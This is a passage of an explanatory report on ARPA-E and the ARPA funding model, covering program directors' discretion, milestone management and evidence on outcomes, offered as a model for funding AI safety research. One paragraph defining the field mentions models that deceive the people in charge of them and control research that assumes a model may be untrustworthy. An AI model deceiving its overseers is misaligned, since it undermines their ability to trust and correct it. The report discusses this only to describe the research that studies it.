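# ARPA-E and mission-oriented energy agencies as models for funding AI safety research

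## Background: the ARPA model, ARPA-E and AI safety research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), pays universities, companies and laboratories to attempt energy technologies too risky for private investors. It does no research of its own. It opened in 2009 and has funded more than 1,700 projects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026). Unusually, technical experts hired for about three years at a time design the agency's programs, choose the projects and can end a project early. ARPA-E copied this arrangement from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and several people have since proposed copying it for AI safety research.

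### How an ordinary grant works

Most public research money reaches scientists through grant competitions. A researcher writes a proposal describing the work and its cost. A panel of experts scores the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. The researcher then largely directs the work, and the funder expects reports but seldom steps in.

There is a good case for leaving researchers alone like this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, backs scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction when they like. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier comparison in which the institute's scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whom the National Institutes of Health had funded to pursue aims fixed in advance.

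They object to how proposals are scored. Nobody can predict the result of a piece of research, so experts disagree, and a funder who averages their opinions ends up with the proposals that the fewest experts object to. Earlier researchers had found that reviewers give novel ideas lower scores, which is a problem for an agency looking for such ideas. In *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026*, a call for early-career scientists, ARPA-E also argues that peer review favors people with longer track records.

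### DARPA after 1958

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed the United States, and early the next year President Eisenhower set up ARPA for high-risk military research outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose rivalry was partly blamed for the American lag. ARPA managed the space program until NASA was running. In 1960 it turned to risky military technology that private firms were not backing. It became DARPA, with the "D" for "Defense", in 1972. By 2018 it had about 100 program managers (DARPA's term for program directors) and a budget of about $3 billion a year.

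In ARPA's early years, very few people had to approve a project before it was funded. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) draws on interviews with people who ran ARPA's computing office in the 1960s. A manager there with a good idea had to persuade only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. In 1966 Robert Taylor, then head of the office, asked the director to fund a plan to link the computers ARPA was paying for. After twenty minutes, the director gave him a million dollars for the project, which became the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet.

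These are proud recollections, most of them recorded more than twenty years later, of an office that spent between 5 and 10 percent of ARPA's money. They also describe something rather different from what people now mean by ARPA-style funding. The computing office picked people it trusted and, as Russell recounts, left them to work largely undisturbed. Quick approvals date from the start, but close supervision and strict milestones have come and gone with the agency's directors. Azoulay and colleagues associate strict milestones with George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s.

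### How ARPA-E came about

The National Academies, the private body that advises the US government on science, proposed an energy version of ARPA in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a 2005 report on American competitiveness. The report called for a very small staff that turned over every three or four years, and a budget of $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years. ARPA-E's budget has never come near $1 billion a year, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) records.

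Congress authorized ARPA-E in August 2007, in the America COMPETES Act, but did not then fund it. An authorization only permits spending, and the money requires a separate appropriation. The Bush administration requested no funds for 2009 and took no steps to open the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), opponents doubted that the DARPA model suited energy and feared that ARPA-E would take money from the Department of Energy's existing research, especially its Office of Science. Congress had shared the second concern. A since-deleted clause barred any money for ARPA-E in fiscal 2008 unless the Office of Science received an increase above inflation, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

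The financial crisis changed the politics, and in 2009 Congress put $400 million for ARPA-E into the economic stimulus, on top of $15 million in the ordinary budget. The agency issued its first call for ideas that spring. It received 3,700 short papers, invited 334 full applications and picked 37 projects, one for every hundred papers. ARPA-E (2009) took the response as proof of "a pent-up hunger" for this kind of research, though applicants may also have been short of money in the recession.

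*Gathering Storm* recommended placing the agency under the department's under secretary for science. Congress instead made it almost freestanding. The President appoints the director with Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. No other program in the department may report to the director, which keeps one person from running ARPA-E alongside something else. The agency also has its own budget line.

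Two earlier attempts help explain the insistence on separateness. From 1977 to 2000, the Department of Energy ran a small division for novel, high-risk energy research. It sat within the ordinary hierarchy, was bound by civil service rules, and never achieved the transformational results its founders hoped for. The Department of Homeland Security opened its own ARPA in 2002, but kept tight control of its budget and mostly steered it toward conventional projects. Both also had little money. The energy division had $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s, and the homeland security agency had $38 million in 2007, when DARPA had $3.1 billion. It is hard to know whether bureaucracy or small budgets held them back.

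ARPA-E's legal goals now sit in the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 16538*. The agency is to develop technologies that

- reduce energy imports,
- reduce energy-related emissions, including greenhouse gases,
- improve energy efficiency in every part of the economy,
- improve the handling of radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel, and
- make energy infrastructure more resilient, reliable and secure.

ARPA-E is also meant to keep the United States ahead in energy technology generally. Congress added the goals on nuclear waste and infrastructure in 2020. The law limits the agency to work that industry is unlikely to take on by itself because of technical and financial uncertainty. Since 2020, applicants have also had to show that they tried to raise private money or that the project could not survive commercially on its own. These requirements are an attempt to write additionality into law, meaning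 that the agency should pay only for work that would not have happened without it.

Congress also gave ARPA-E special hiring powers. The director may appoint up to 120 scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to civil service law, and may pay them more than most federal scientists earn. But the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget request, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, shows a staff equivalent to only 63 full-time posts. Program directors serve terms of up to three years, which the director may renew. The agency can fund work through grants, cash prizes and "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many of the usual federal contracting rules. It mostly uses cooperative agreements, which give it a say in the technical direction of the work.

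### The four features of the ARPA model

From here on, "ARPA" means a funder whose expert staff serve short terms, design programs, choose projects and actively manage them toward a mission. Azoulay and colleagues break this model down into four features shared by DARPA and ARPA-E. All four authors had worked on the National Academies' 2017 assessment of ARPA-E, so the two accounts are not independent.

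**Flexible organization.** The agency operates separately from the rest of its parent department and has few layers of management. It hires staff for fixed terms, outside the normal rules, and can write unusual contracts.

Program directors build programs around white space, meaning promising technical areas that other public and private funders neglect. White space may be a gap in the funding pipeline, such as a technology that has outgrown university grants but cannot yet attract a company, or a capability just beyond what anyone can currently build. Program directors look for these areas themselves rather than getting a list from senior management.

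**Discretion in selection.** A program director uses expert judgment to decide which proposals to fund. DARPA's managers can do this without outside review. ARPA-E collects outside reviews, partly because clean energy is more politically exposed than defense, but its program directors treat them as advice and often choose a lower-scoring proposal over a higher-scoring one.

**Active project management.** Staff review each project regularly against milestones, and they can change its tasks, budget or length, or end it.

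Together, these features shift decisions from researchers and reviewers to the funder's staff. This seems an odd way to encourage exploration, given the evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Azoulay and colleagues argue that exploration still happens, but that the program director takes the risks, by choosing the problem and the set of projects. The model therefore depends on hiring unusually good program directors.

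They also suspect that the features work only together. For instance, a funder who picks controversial projects and then never checks on them may do worse than one who sticks to peer review. When they wrote, nobody had tested this hypothesis on research programs. It matters to anyone thinking of borrowing just one or two of the features.

### One program from idea to closed awards

*People, Places & Things* (Price, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study of ARPA-E's first decade, defines a program as a set of projects built around a specific technological need. Each program has a budget and eventually ends. Most of what follows comes from the 2017 assessment, and some details may have changed since. Program directors and their discretion are still central to the agency, according to a second National Academies review summarized in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry,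 2026).

A program usually starts in a job interview, where candidates for program director pitch an idea. The successful candidates arrive with the beginnings of a program. They then do what the agency calls a deep dive, which involves reading the literature, visiting laboratories and companies, and asking colleagues elsewhere in the department what they are working on. One early program director spent six months canvassing the power-grid field this way. According to one program director, blank stares and predictions of failure are signs of being on the right track.

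Next the program director holds a workshop where researchers, engineers and business people try to agree on the state of the art and on targets that are aggressive but reachable. The other program directors then look for flaws in the proposal, in a debate the agency calls "constructive confrontation". If the proposal withstands this criticism and the agency's director approves it, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals. This process can take up to 18 months, half of a three-year term, so most program directors create only one program.

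The call sets numerical targets. MOSAIC, a solar program that ARPA-E announced in December 2014, sought panels that would convert 50 percent more sunlight into electricity than ordinary flat ones. In one category, for very sunny regions, a panel had to convert more than 30 percent of the solar energy into electricity, cost less than $125 per square meter to make, be under 2.5 centimeters high and lose less than 1 percent of its performance a year. GRIDS, a 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid, required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues report that the wider industry adopted that figure as its benchmark, though their only example is one battery maker.

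Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score it, giving equal weight to the technology's potential impact and to technical merit. The program director uses the scores and comments to list the applicants to encourage, and a review board, which the director usually chairs, settles the list. The agency discourages the rest, which saves them the work of a full application.

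Full applications go to a panel of reviewers who meet in person. Impact, technical merit and the team's qualifications each count for 30 percent of the score, and the management plan counts for 10 percent. Applicants see the comments and may reply, usually in four pages or less, an opportunity DARPA does not offer. The board then makes recommendations and the agency's director makes the final choice, but neither has to follow the scores.

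Winning teams negotiate with ARPA-E for about 90 days. The program director and research team start from the result they hope for and work backward to a series of yes-or-no milestones. Teams tend to offer milestones they know they can meet, while the agency pushes for ones that go "to the edge, but not over". Each team also writes a plan for getting its technology to market and normally covers at least a fifth of the cost, less for universities and small firms. ARPA-E sets aside the whole award on the first day, so a later budget cut cannot defund a project that is doing well. Awards averaged $2.7 million in 2017. Small proof-of-concept projects ran for 6 to 18 months, and larger development projects typically ran for three years.

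During the project, the team reports every quarter, and the program director visits, calls and gives written feedback. From about the second year, the agency starts to act on the yes-or-no milestones, and can let the project continue, redirect it, put it on hold, suspend it or end it. By May 2015, the agency had funded roughly 400 projects and ended 21 of them early for missing milestones.

When the agreement expires, ARPA-E expects someone else to pay for the next stage. It may extend a promising project while the team looks for money, and since 2019 it has run a separate competition, SCALEUP, for past winners who need to prove their technology at a larger scale. The program director has often left by the time the agreement expires, because a director who spends 18 months designing a program of three-year projects would need a second term to see them finish.

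ARPA-E pairs these focused programs with open calls, which accept ideas from any area of energy. The agency's first staff wanted to find good ideas that nobody at the agency had thought of, and hoped that some would inspire new programs. ARPA-E has held an open call every three years since 2009, most recently in 2024, and plans another for 2027. By 2017, open calls accounted for about a third of its funding.

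### ARPA-E and its neighbors in the Department of Energy

ARPA-E is one of several research funders in the Department of Energy. The Office of Science funds basic research, such as high-energy physics, which may have no product in view. Each applied office covers a family of technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026) lists separate headings for efficiency and renewable energy, nuclear energy, and fossil and geothermal energy, among others. The applied offices often work from long-term roadmaps and fund a technology through many stages of development.

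ARPA-E funds ideas that have some science behind them but no working prototype. It pays for a single effort of about three years and then expects to hand the technology over. It can also drop work more easily than the renewables office, because its programs close when their projects end. The renewables office, which had some 700 employees at the time of the 2017 assessment, has permanent staff and continuing commitments.

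### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities or behavior, and limit the harm they can do. Alignment researchers try to train systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained models. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people in charge of them. AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring and restrictions that would work even if it is. A smaller group works on formal verification, which uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a written specification.

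As of late 2026, much AI safety research happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have the models and computing power, and they fund their own safety teams. They generally do not publish separate figures for what those teams cost, so any total for the field is a rough estimate. Philanthropists support a good deal of the research at nonprofits and universities. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models and makes grants to outside researchers. The US National Science Foundation has run a conventional grant competition on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

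The UK also has an ARPA-type agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament passed the law creating it in 2022, and it was established in January 2023. ARIA covers science and technology in general, and its Programme Directors have roughly the same job as ARPA-E's program directors. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, applies the model directly to AI safety.

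## How program directors choose and manage projects

An ARPA-E program director can recommend a project for funding regardless of what outside reviewers thought of it. Once the project is running, the director can change its milestones, budget or length, or recommend ending it. A funder could have either of these powers without the other. For example, a foundation might choose researchers on intuition and then leave them alone.

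The National Academies point out that the law both authorizes and obliges ARPA-E's program directors to recommend ending projects that fall short.

ARPA-E's director makes the final funding decisions but nearly always accepts the program director's choices, according to staff interviewed by Goldstein and Kearney. Their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), uses the agency's confidential selection records for what they describe as the first quantitative study of individual discretion in research funding.

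### How far scores predicted awards

ARPA-E collects outside reviews of proposals but lets program directors overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the projects the agency funded with those it would have funded by following the reviewers' scores.

Goldstein and Kearney began their study of ARPA-E proposals as consultants to the National Academies' 2017 assessment. Their sample contains 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 programs between 2009 and 2015. They left out the open calls, where several program directors decide together. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management, and Goldstein and Kearney combined the four scores into an overall score using the weights in each call. Most proposals had two to four reviewers. The average overall score was 3.4, and ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

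ARPA-E favored proposals with higher scores but did not select on scores alone. Within a program, a proposal with a mean score one point higher was 19 percentage points more likely to win. If ARPA-E had simply selected the top-scoring proposals, the difference would have been 47 percentage points. Mean scores explained at most 13 percent of the variation in which proposals won.

Goldstein and Kearney measured how often program directors overruled the reviewers by counting the funded projects that would have lost on scores alone. If a program funded nine projects, for example, they ranked its proposals by mean score and called any funded project ranked below ninth "promoted". Of the 165 projects in their sample that had ended by the close of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. By this measure, program directors were closer to ignoring the scores than to following them, since ignoring them altogether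 would have produced a figure of around 69 percent, the same as the share of proposals that ARPA-E rejected.

The share of projects selected because of discretion ranged from about 30 percent in one program to 91 percent in another, according to an earlier analysis of the agency's records done for the National Academies.

Of the reviewers' four criteria, merit and impact scores predicted selection, while qualifications and management scores had little or no relation to it. This is a little surprising, since qualifications usually made up 30 percent of the overall score and, according to PolicyRisk's summary, the law requires program directors to consider an applicant's ability along with novelty and commercial potential. But it fits ARPA-E's complaint that ordinary peer review favors people with long track records.

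### Why averaging favors the safe proposal

Take two invented proposals, each with three reviewers.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Disputed | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A funder that ranks by mean score treats the two proposals as equals. But if winning requires a mean of 4, the steady proposal can get there if each reviewer raises their score by one point. The disputed proposal cannot get there while the third reviewer gives it a 1, because even with a 5 from both of the others its mean would be only 3.67. The higher the required mean, the more agreement a proposal needs. Experts probably agree most readily about work that resembles what they have seen before.

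The mean also leaves out how much the funder could gain. Suppose a 5 stands for a technology worth $100 million, a 3 for one worth $5 million and a 1 for a failure, and the three reviewers of the disputed proposal are equally likely to be right. The steady proposal is then worth $5 million. The disputed one is worth $35 million on average, although it has a two-in-three chance of doing no better than the steady one.

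This comparison depends on how much a great success is worth. If a 5 were worth $10 million instead of $100 million, the two proposals would be equally valuable. ARPA-E has a good reason to back the disputed proposal because the agency exists to find rare, large successes, but a funder looking for modest improvements has no particular reason to choose it.

ARPA-E's program directors tended to favor proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney found that, among proposals with the same mean score, the chance of selection rose by about 14 percentage points for each extra point of standard deviation (a measure of how far scores lie from their mean). Most proposals' standard deviations differed by much less than a full point, and a more typical difference of half a point would correspond to a gap of about 7 percentage points.

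This result is not very solid. It lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, for which a standard deviation means little. There is stronger evidence that program directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly, even if another had scored them low. When Goldstein and Kearney put the highest and lowest scores into the same analysis, an extra point on the highest score was associated with an increase of 16 percentage points in the chance of selection, while the lowest score had no detectable effect. Program directors may have been looking for proposals with a strong supporter among the reviewers, and reviewers tend to disagree more about such proposals. The median score also predicted selection, so program directors did not routinely go against the majority.

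Several program directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Goldstein and Kearney therefore searched 3,561 reviews for fifteen words that might signal risk or originality, such as "novel", "risky" and "unproven". After they accounted for scores, only "creative" predicted selection. If one reviewer out of three used the word, the proposal's chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. This is thin evidence, because the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews and one of fifteen words could predict selection by chance.

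A program director also reads every proposal, while the typical reviewer in the sample wrote only six reviews, so the director is better placed to put together a varied set of projects. BEEST, a 2010 program on batteries for electric cars, received 74 proposals and selected nine. Its projects included new anode materials, new ways of manufacturing batteries and designs without lithium. In a program like this, a good proposal for another anode might lose to a lower-scoring one for something different, because the program can succeed if a single approach works. Goldstein and Kearney heard this reasoning in interviews but could not test it with their data.

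ARPA-E favors disputed proposals, unlike the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which relies on peer review. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that risky NIH grants were renewed at markedly lower rates than safer ones. The gap was largest in novel areas of research and for inexperienced investigators.

### Whether overruling reviewers had a cost

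If reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, overruling them should lead to worse projects. Researchers disagree about how well NIH reviewers do this. Li and Agha, whom the National Academies cite, found that among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same grants and, as Goldstein and Kearney report, found that scores predicted performance only at the very top of the range.

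Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted ARPA-E projects with the rest on whether each had produced a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. Thirteen of their fifteen comparisons, which used rankings by mean, lowest and highest score, showed no significant difference. In the other two, projects whose lowest score would have ruled them out were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and, less certainly, 11 points less likely to have produced any measurable output.

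Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion did not significantly reduce short-term performance. This is a fair description of their results, but it is weaker than it sounds because, with only 165 projects, the margins of error are wide. When they ranked by mean score, their estimate was compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application.

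The comparison is also not quite the one a funder would want. Each promoted project took the place of a higher-scoring proposal that ARPA-E turned down, and nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. (Kearney also has a stake of sorts, as an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

The study period may also have been too short to judge the projects. The oldest in the sample had started only six years before it ended, and a new energy technology can take decades to spread. The 2017 committee thought promoted projects might eventually match the others on average but vary more, with more big successes and more complete failures. If so, comparing averages would miss the main effect of program directors' discretion.

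### Changing and ending projects

A funder can take on riskier projects if it can end them at little cost. Suppose the two invented proposals described earlier would each cost $3 million over three years, and that one year's work would show whether the third reviewer was right about the disputed one. A funder that is willing to stop at that point saves $2 million one time in three, so the disputed project costs about $2.3 million on average, while the steady project still costs $3 million.

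Economists call the freedom to act later, without any obligation to do so, a real option, by analogy with financial options to buy or sell shares. Options are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) analyzed ARPA-E's project management in these terms in *Know when to fold ‘em*. Staff can abandon a project, cut its budget or timeline, or expand either of them. The study found that staff changed projects frequently, timelines most of all, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance.

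Outright abandonment was rare. The National Academies counted 25 early endings among 440 projects, or about 6 percent. They describe all 440 as completed, but elsewhere in the same chapter they give 234 as the number completed by the end of 2015. If the 25 all belong to that smaller group, the rate is closer to 11 percent. (An ARPA-type agency can also abandon work before it starts, as ARIA did when it cancelled a funding call in Safeguarded AI.)

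On average, project budgets rose by $0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned, a long extension for projects that were typically planned to last two or three years.

Every quarter, the program director rates each project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track, a yellow project has missed milestones but can recover, and a red project has missed a major yes-or-no milestone and may not recover. In the years the 2017 committee examined, 55 percent of ratings were green, 38 percent were yellow and 7 percent were red. The table shows how projects with each rating fared in the following quarter.

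| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter, which is a reason to prefer judgment to fixed rules. Nearly all the projects that ARPA-E ended early were red at the end, but some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to their full term. A rule that automatically ended any project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped them. Such a project might have been red because its lead researcher was ill for a few months.

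Milestones change as well. When a team misses one, the program director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets its milestones easily, the program director may make later ones harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change was probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record edits to existing milestones.

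This flexibility suits uncertain research, but it makes the ratings hard to interpret. The same program director may choose a project, negotiate its milestones, rate its progress against them and then revise them when the team falls behind. A project can therefore be rated green without achieving what the team originally promised.

It is also hard to know how much good the interventions do. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a shortened timeline or reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size. For example, a project that staff cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to be less likely to produce them than one that started with $2 million. Staff may have spotted weak projects and limited the losses, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, for instance by forcing teams to drop half-finished experiments. To tell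 which, a funder would need to compare projects that were doing equally badly, some of which it cut and some of which it left alone.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make mission-oriented funding more productive when the funder also tolerates high risk at the outset.

There is a theoretical case for leaving struggling projects alone. Manso, whose 2011 work the 2017 committee discusses, argued that people explore new directions when their funder tolerates early failure and gives them plenty of time, and that strict rules for ending failed projects suit incremental work. So the threat of termination might push ARPA-E's teams toward less risky research, which would defeat the purpose of picking risky projects.

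ARPA-E seems to have been more lenient than this worry implies, though. In its early years the agency ended few projects, usually tried to find out what had gone wrong before acting, and on average gave projects more time. That may be closer to the patience Manso recommended than to the strict contracts he warned about. ARPA-E's record does not show how the threat of losing funding affected teams' behavior.

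### The people who use this discretion

In 2017 the National Academies identified three strengths in ARPA-E's organization: a director with the technical and leadership skills to sustain staff independence, program directors with real authority, and active management of projects. They did not claim that these strengths are necessary or sufficient for an agency to succeed.

Much of the evidence on the agency's culture came from conversations with people who had worked there. Nearly all of them brought up "constructive confrontation", a practice ARPA-E adapted from the chipmaker Intel. Several former program directors said that the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. Twice a month, all the program directors had to be in the office to criticize each other's plans and share lessons. People who chose to work at an agency may be generous about its culture,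 but the selection records support their main point by showing that program directors often departed from the reviewers' advice.

The committee also collected data on 32 program directors. All had research doctorates, and 29 were men. About a third had worked only in industry, slightly fewer had worked only in universities, and the rest had worked in both. Those who spoke to the committee liked the chance to work on new ideas and the size of the budget. A program director could support roughly 20 projects, compared with two or three at even the largest technology or venture capital firm. The time limit also motivated them, because they had only a few years to make a difference.

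ARPA-E found program directors mainly by word of mouth. Current and former staff suggested candidates, and a senior official asked for more names at the agency's events.

Lowry reports the second National Academies committee's finding that, by 2026, hiring had shifted toward people late in their careers and people from the national laboratories, and away from those who had worked only in industry. Many program directors had held leadership positions before they joined, but a large majority had never had a role at a startup.

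ARPA-E expects its program directors to think about how a technology will reach the market, so a lack of startup experience could be a weakness. It is less clear that older staff take fewer risks, because someone near the end of a career may care less about a failed program than someone who needs another job in three years. Word-of-mouth recruiting may have contributed to the drift, since people tend to recommend others like themselves, though that is a guess.

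The committee advised ARPA-E to recruit actively from a range of career stages and kinds of expertise. It also recommended performance measures that reward risk taking while keeping investments focused on gaps in energy technology. Such measures are difficult to design because badly chosen projects also fail, so an agency cannot just give credit for failures. It would have to judge whether a choice was reasonable given what the program director knew at the time. The spread of reviewers' scores, which ARPA-E already has, might be one rough indicator of risk.

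Apart from its criticism of hiring, the second committee strongly endorsed the agency's organization. ARPA-E paid for the evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that one committee member had previously worked at the agency and now supervises people with ARPA-E funding. These ties make the criticism more credible, though they are no reason to dismiss the endorsement.

The shift in hiring also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the selection study. Its data end in 2015, so it covers only the agency's early program directors. Their successors have different backgrounds and may be more or less cautious.

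### FASTER

Even with this discretion, ARPA-E is not especially quick, because designing a program, reviewing applications and negotiating awards all take months. In December 2026 the agency launched FASTER, a separate route for exploratory research. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a test of a new approach. ARPA-E wants to make funding decisions sooner, develop scientific talent and find opportunities outside its established programs.

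ARPA-E has tried something similar before. An earlier call, SPARKS, which the New Jersey Institute of Technology circulated to its researchers, continuously offered rapid support for early-stage work. Applicants could propose a concept in an area the agency did not yet cover, or one that might improve an existing program. ARPA-E also intended some of the awards to produce information it could use to design new programs.

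Small exploratory awards like these also work as options. They let the agency learn whether a field deserves a full program before it commits tens of millions of dollars. The risk is that a funder that saves time by shortening outside review relies even more on its own staff's judgment and has fewer scores to check that judgment against afterward. FASTER is too new to have produced any results.

### Favoritism, talent and memory

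A program director who can overrule reviewers can also use that power to favor friends. Defenders of peer review value it partly because it is hard to corrupt or manipulate for political ends, and agencies that pass over the highest-scoring proposals receive complaints about fairness.

ARPA-E has some protections against favoritism. A program director with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague, who runs its review and manages the project if it wins. Outside reviewers also assess proposals, and the agency director has the final say. These rules would probably catch a program director who funded a former business partner, but they would be less effective against one who favors a familiar school of thought or people whose work he or she has admired for years.

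Goldstein and Kearney did not test whether winners had ties to the program directors who chose them, and they removed identifying details from the records to protect applicants. The weak link between qualifications scores and awards is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that program directors were not just rewarding eminent people. Critics have long complained about "old boy" networks among peer reviewers, too. In a small field, where the same few dozen people are applicants, reviewers and candidates for program director, neither system protects much against favoritism.

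Even an honest program director may have poor judgment. The National Academies cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues of companies that screened job applicants with a test but let managers overrule it. Managers presumably did so when they thought the test had missed something, but the people they hired despite low scores tended to leave sooner than those with higher scores.

Program directors could be making the same mistake despite their technical expertise. In a randomized experiment that the National Academies also cite, Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty. A program director who has just spent a year studying a field is a specialist in this sense, and may be too hard on the proposals they understand best.

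Fixed terms help limit the damage from a program director with bad judgment, who usually shapes one program and then leaves. They also reduce the temptation to build a record of safe successes, because nobody expects a long career at the agency. Criticism from colleagues and the need for the agency director's approval provide some further check. Still, programs differed so much in how closely they followed review scores that an applicant's chances may have depended a good deal on who was in charge. The checks would also weaken if ARPA-E hired badly for several years in a row, because the colleagues offering criticism would be bad hires too.

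Fixed terms also mean that program directors can leave before their projects end. In the 2017 assessment, 70 percent of projects changed program director at least once. The committee expected that these handovers might harm projects but found no evidence that they did, even after controlling for other variables. The technical contractors who support program directors are there partly to smooth the handovers.

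That finding concerns individual projects, and the agency could still be losing knowledge that would help it choose later ones. At the time of the 2017 assessment, ARPA-E's database recorded when staff added or deleted a milestone, but the agency did not systematically record why. A program director who drops a milestone has often learned that some approach does not work, and much of that knowledge is lost when the director leaves. A few sentences of explanation with each change would preserve more of it with little effort. In 2026 the second committee was still urging ARPA-E to better measure and share the lessons of projects that had missed their milestones.

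## What ARPA-E's projects produced compared with other funding

Startups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 went on to file patents at about twice the rate of similar clean-technology companies, but the same comparison did not show that they did better as businesses. It is unclear how much of the extra patenting ARPA-E caused, since the agency may have picked companies that were already more inventive.

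### Selection and treatment

Suppose ten startups with ARPA-E awards go on to file 40 patents in total, while ten similar startups without awards file 20. The extra 20 could be a treatment effect, meaning that the agency's money and advice led to them, or a selection effect, meaning that program directors picked companies that would have filed 40 patents anyway. The totals would be the same in either case, or if both effects contributed.

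A funder could separate the two effects by choosing winners at random from a pool of good applicants. ARPA-E does not do this, so evaluators have to compare its winners with similar companies. The results depend heavily on which companies they choose.

### A cleaner test on small business grants

The Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program comes closer to an experiment. SBIR requires federal agencies with large research budgets to spend a fixed share of those budgets on small firms. A firm first competes for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, which pays for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years.

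Department officials rank an average of 11 applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the number of awards. If there are two awards, the firms ranked second and third are probably similar, but only the second gets the money. Comparing such pairs across many competitions, a method called regression discontinuity design, is almost as good as assigning grants at random.

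*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) showed that a Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) is a fuller study, covering more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It found that winners had about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had without the grant.

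They also patented more. The 2019 analysis estimates an increase of about 250 percent, giving more weight to patents that later patents cite. The National Academies, summarizing the 2017 paper, report an increase of at least 30 percent on a similar measure. Because these estimates are so far apart, they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Phase 2 grants achieved much less for the money. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. The patent estimate may also be too high. Phase 2 competitions have too few applicants for the ranking method, so Howell compared winners with losers directly, and the winners may have been better firms.

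The firms that applied for Phase 2 were also a poor selection. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, Howell reports that almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied, and that those that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to. This was partly because the program barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

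Phase 1 grants helped young firms with few patents most, and their effect on patenting shrank by about 20 percent for each SBIR award a firm had already won. Among larger firms that had won many awards, the grants seem to have displaced private money. ARPA-E's awards are closer in size to Phase 2 than Phase 1 grants, so the strong Phase 1 results do not necessarily apply to them.

Howell's summary also describes a study of the US Air Force's version of the program, which is relevant to how tightly a funder should specify what it wants. The Air Force traditionally ran competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint. From 2018 it also let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital, patent and have the military adopt its technology, while winning a narrow one had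 no measurable effect on any of these.

ARPA-E falls in between. Its open calls resemble the Air Force's open competitions, while its focused programs set numerical targets and usually let applicants decide how to meet them. The Air Force results are therefore evidence against dictating solutions, but they are less informative about setting only the goal.

Howell's method requires a ranking that determines which proposals win funding. ARPA-E has no such ranking because its program directors can pass over proposals with high scores, and often do. This discretion is central to the ARPA model, but it also makes the model harder to evaluate.

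### Startups that won awards in 2010

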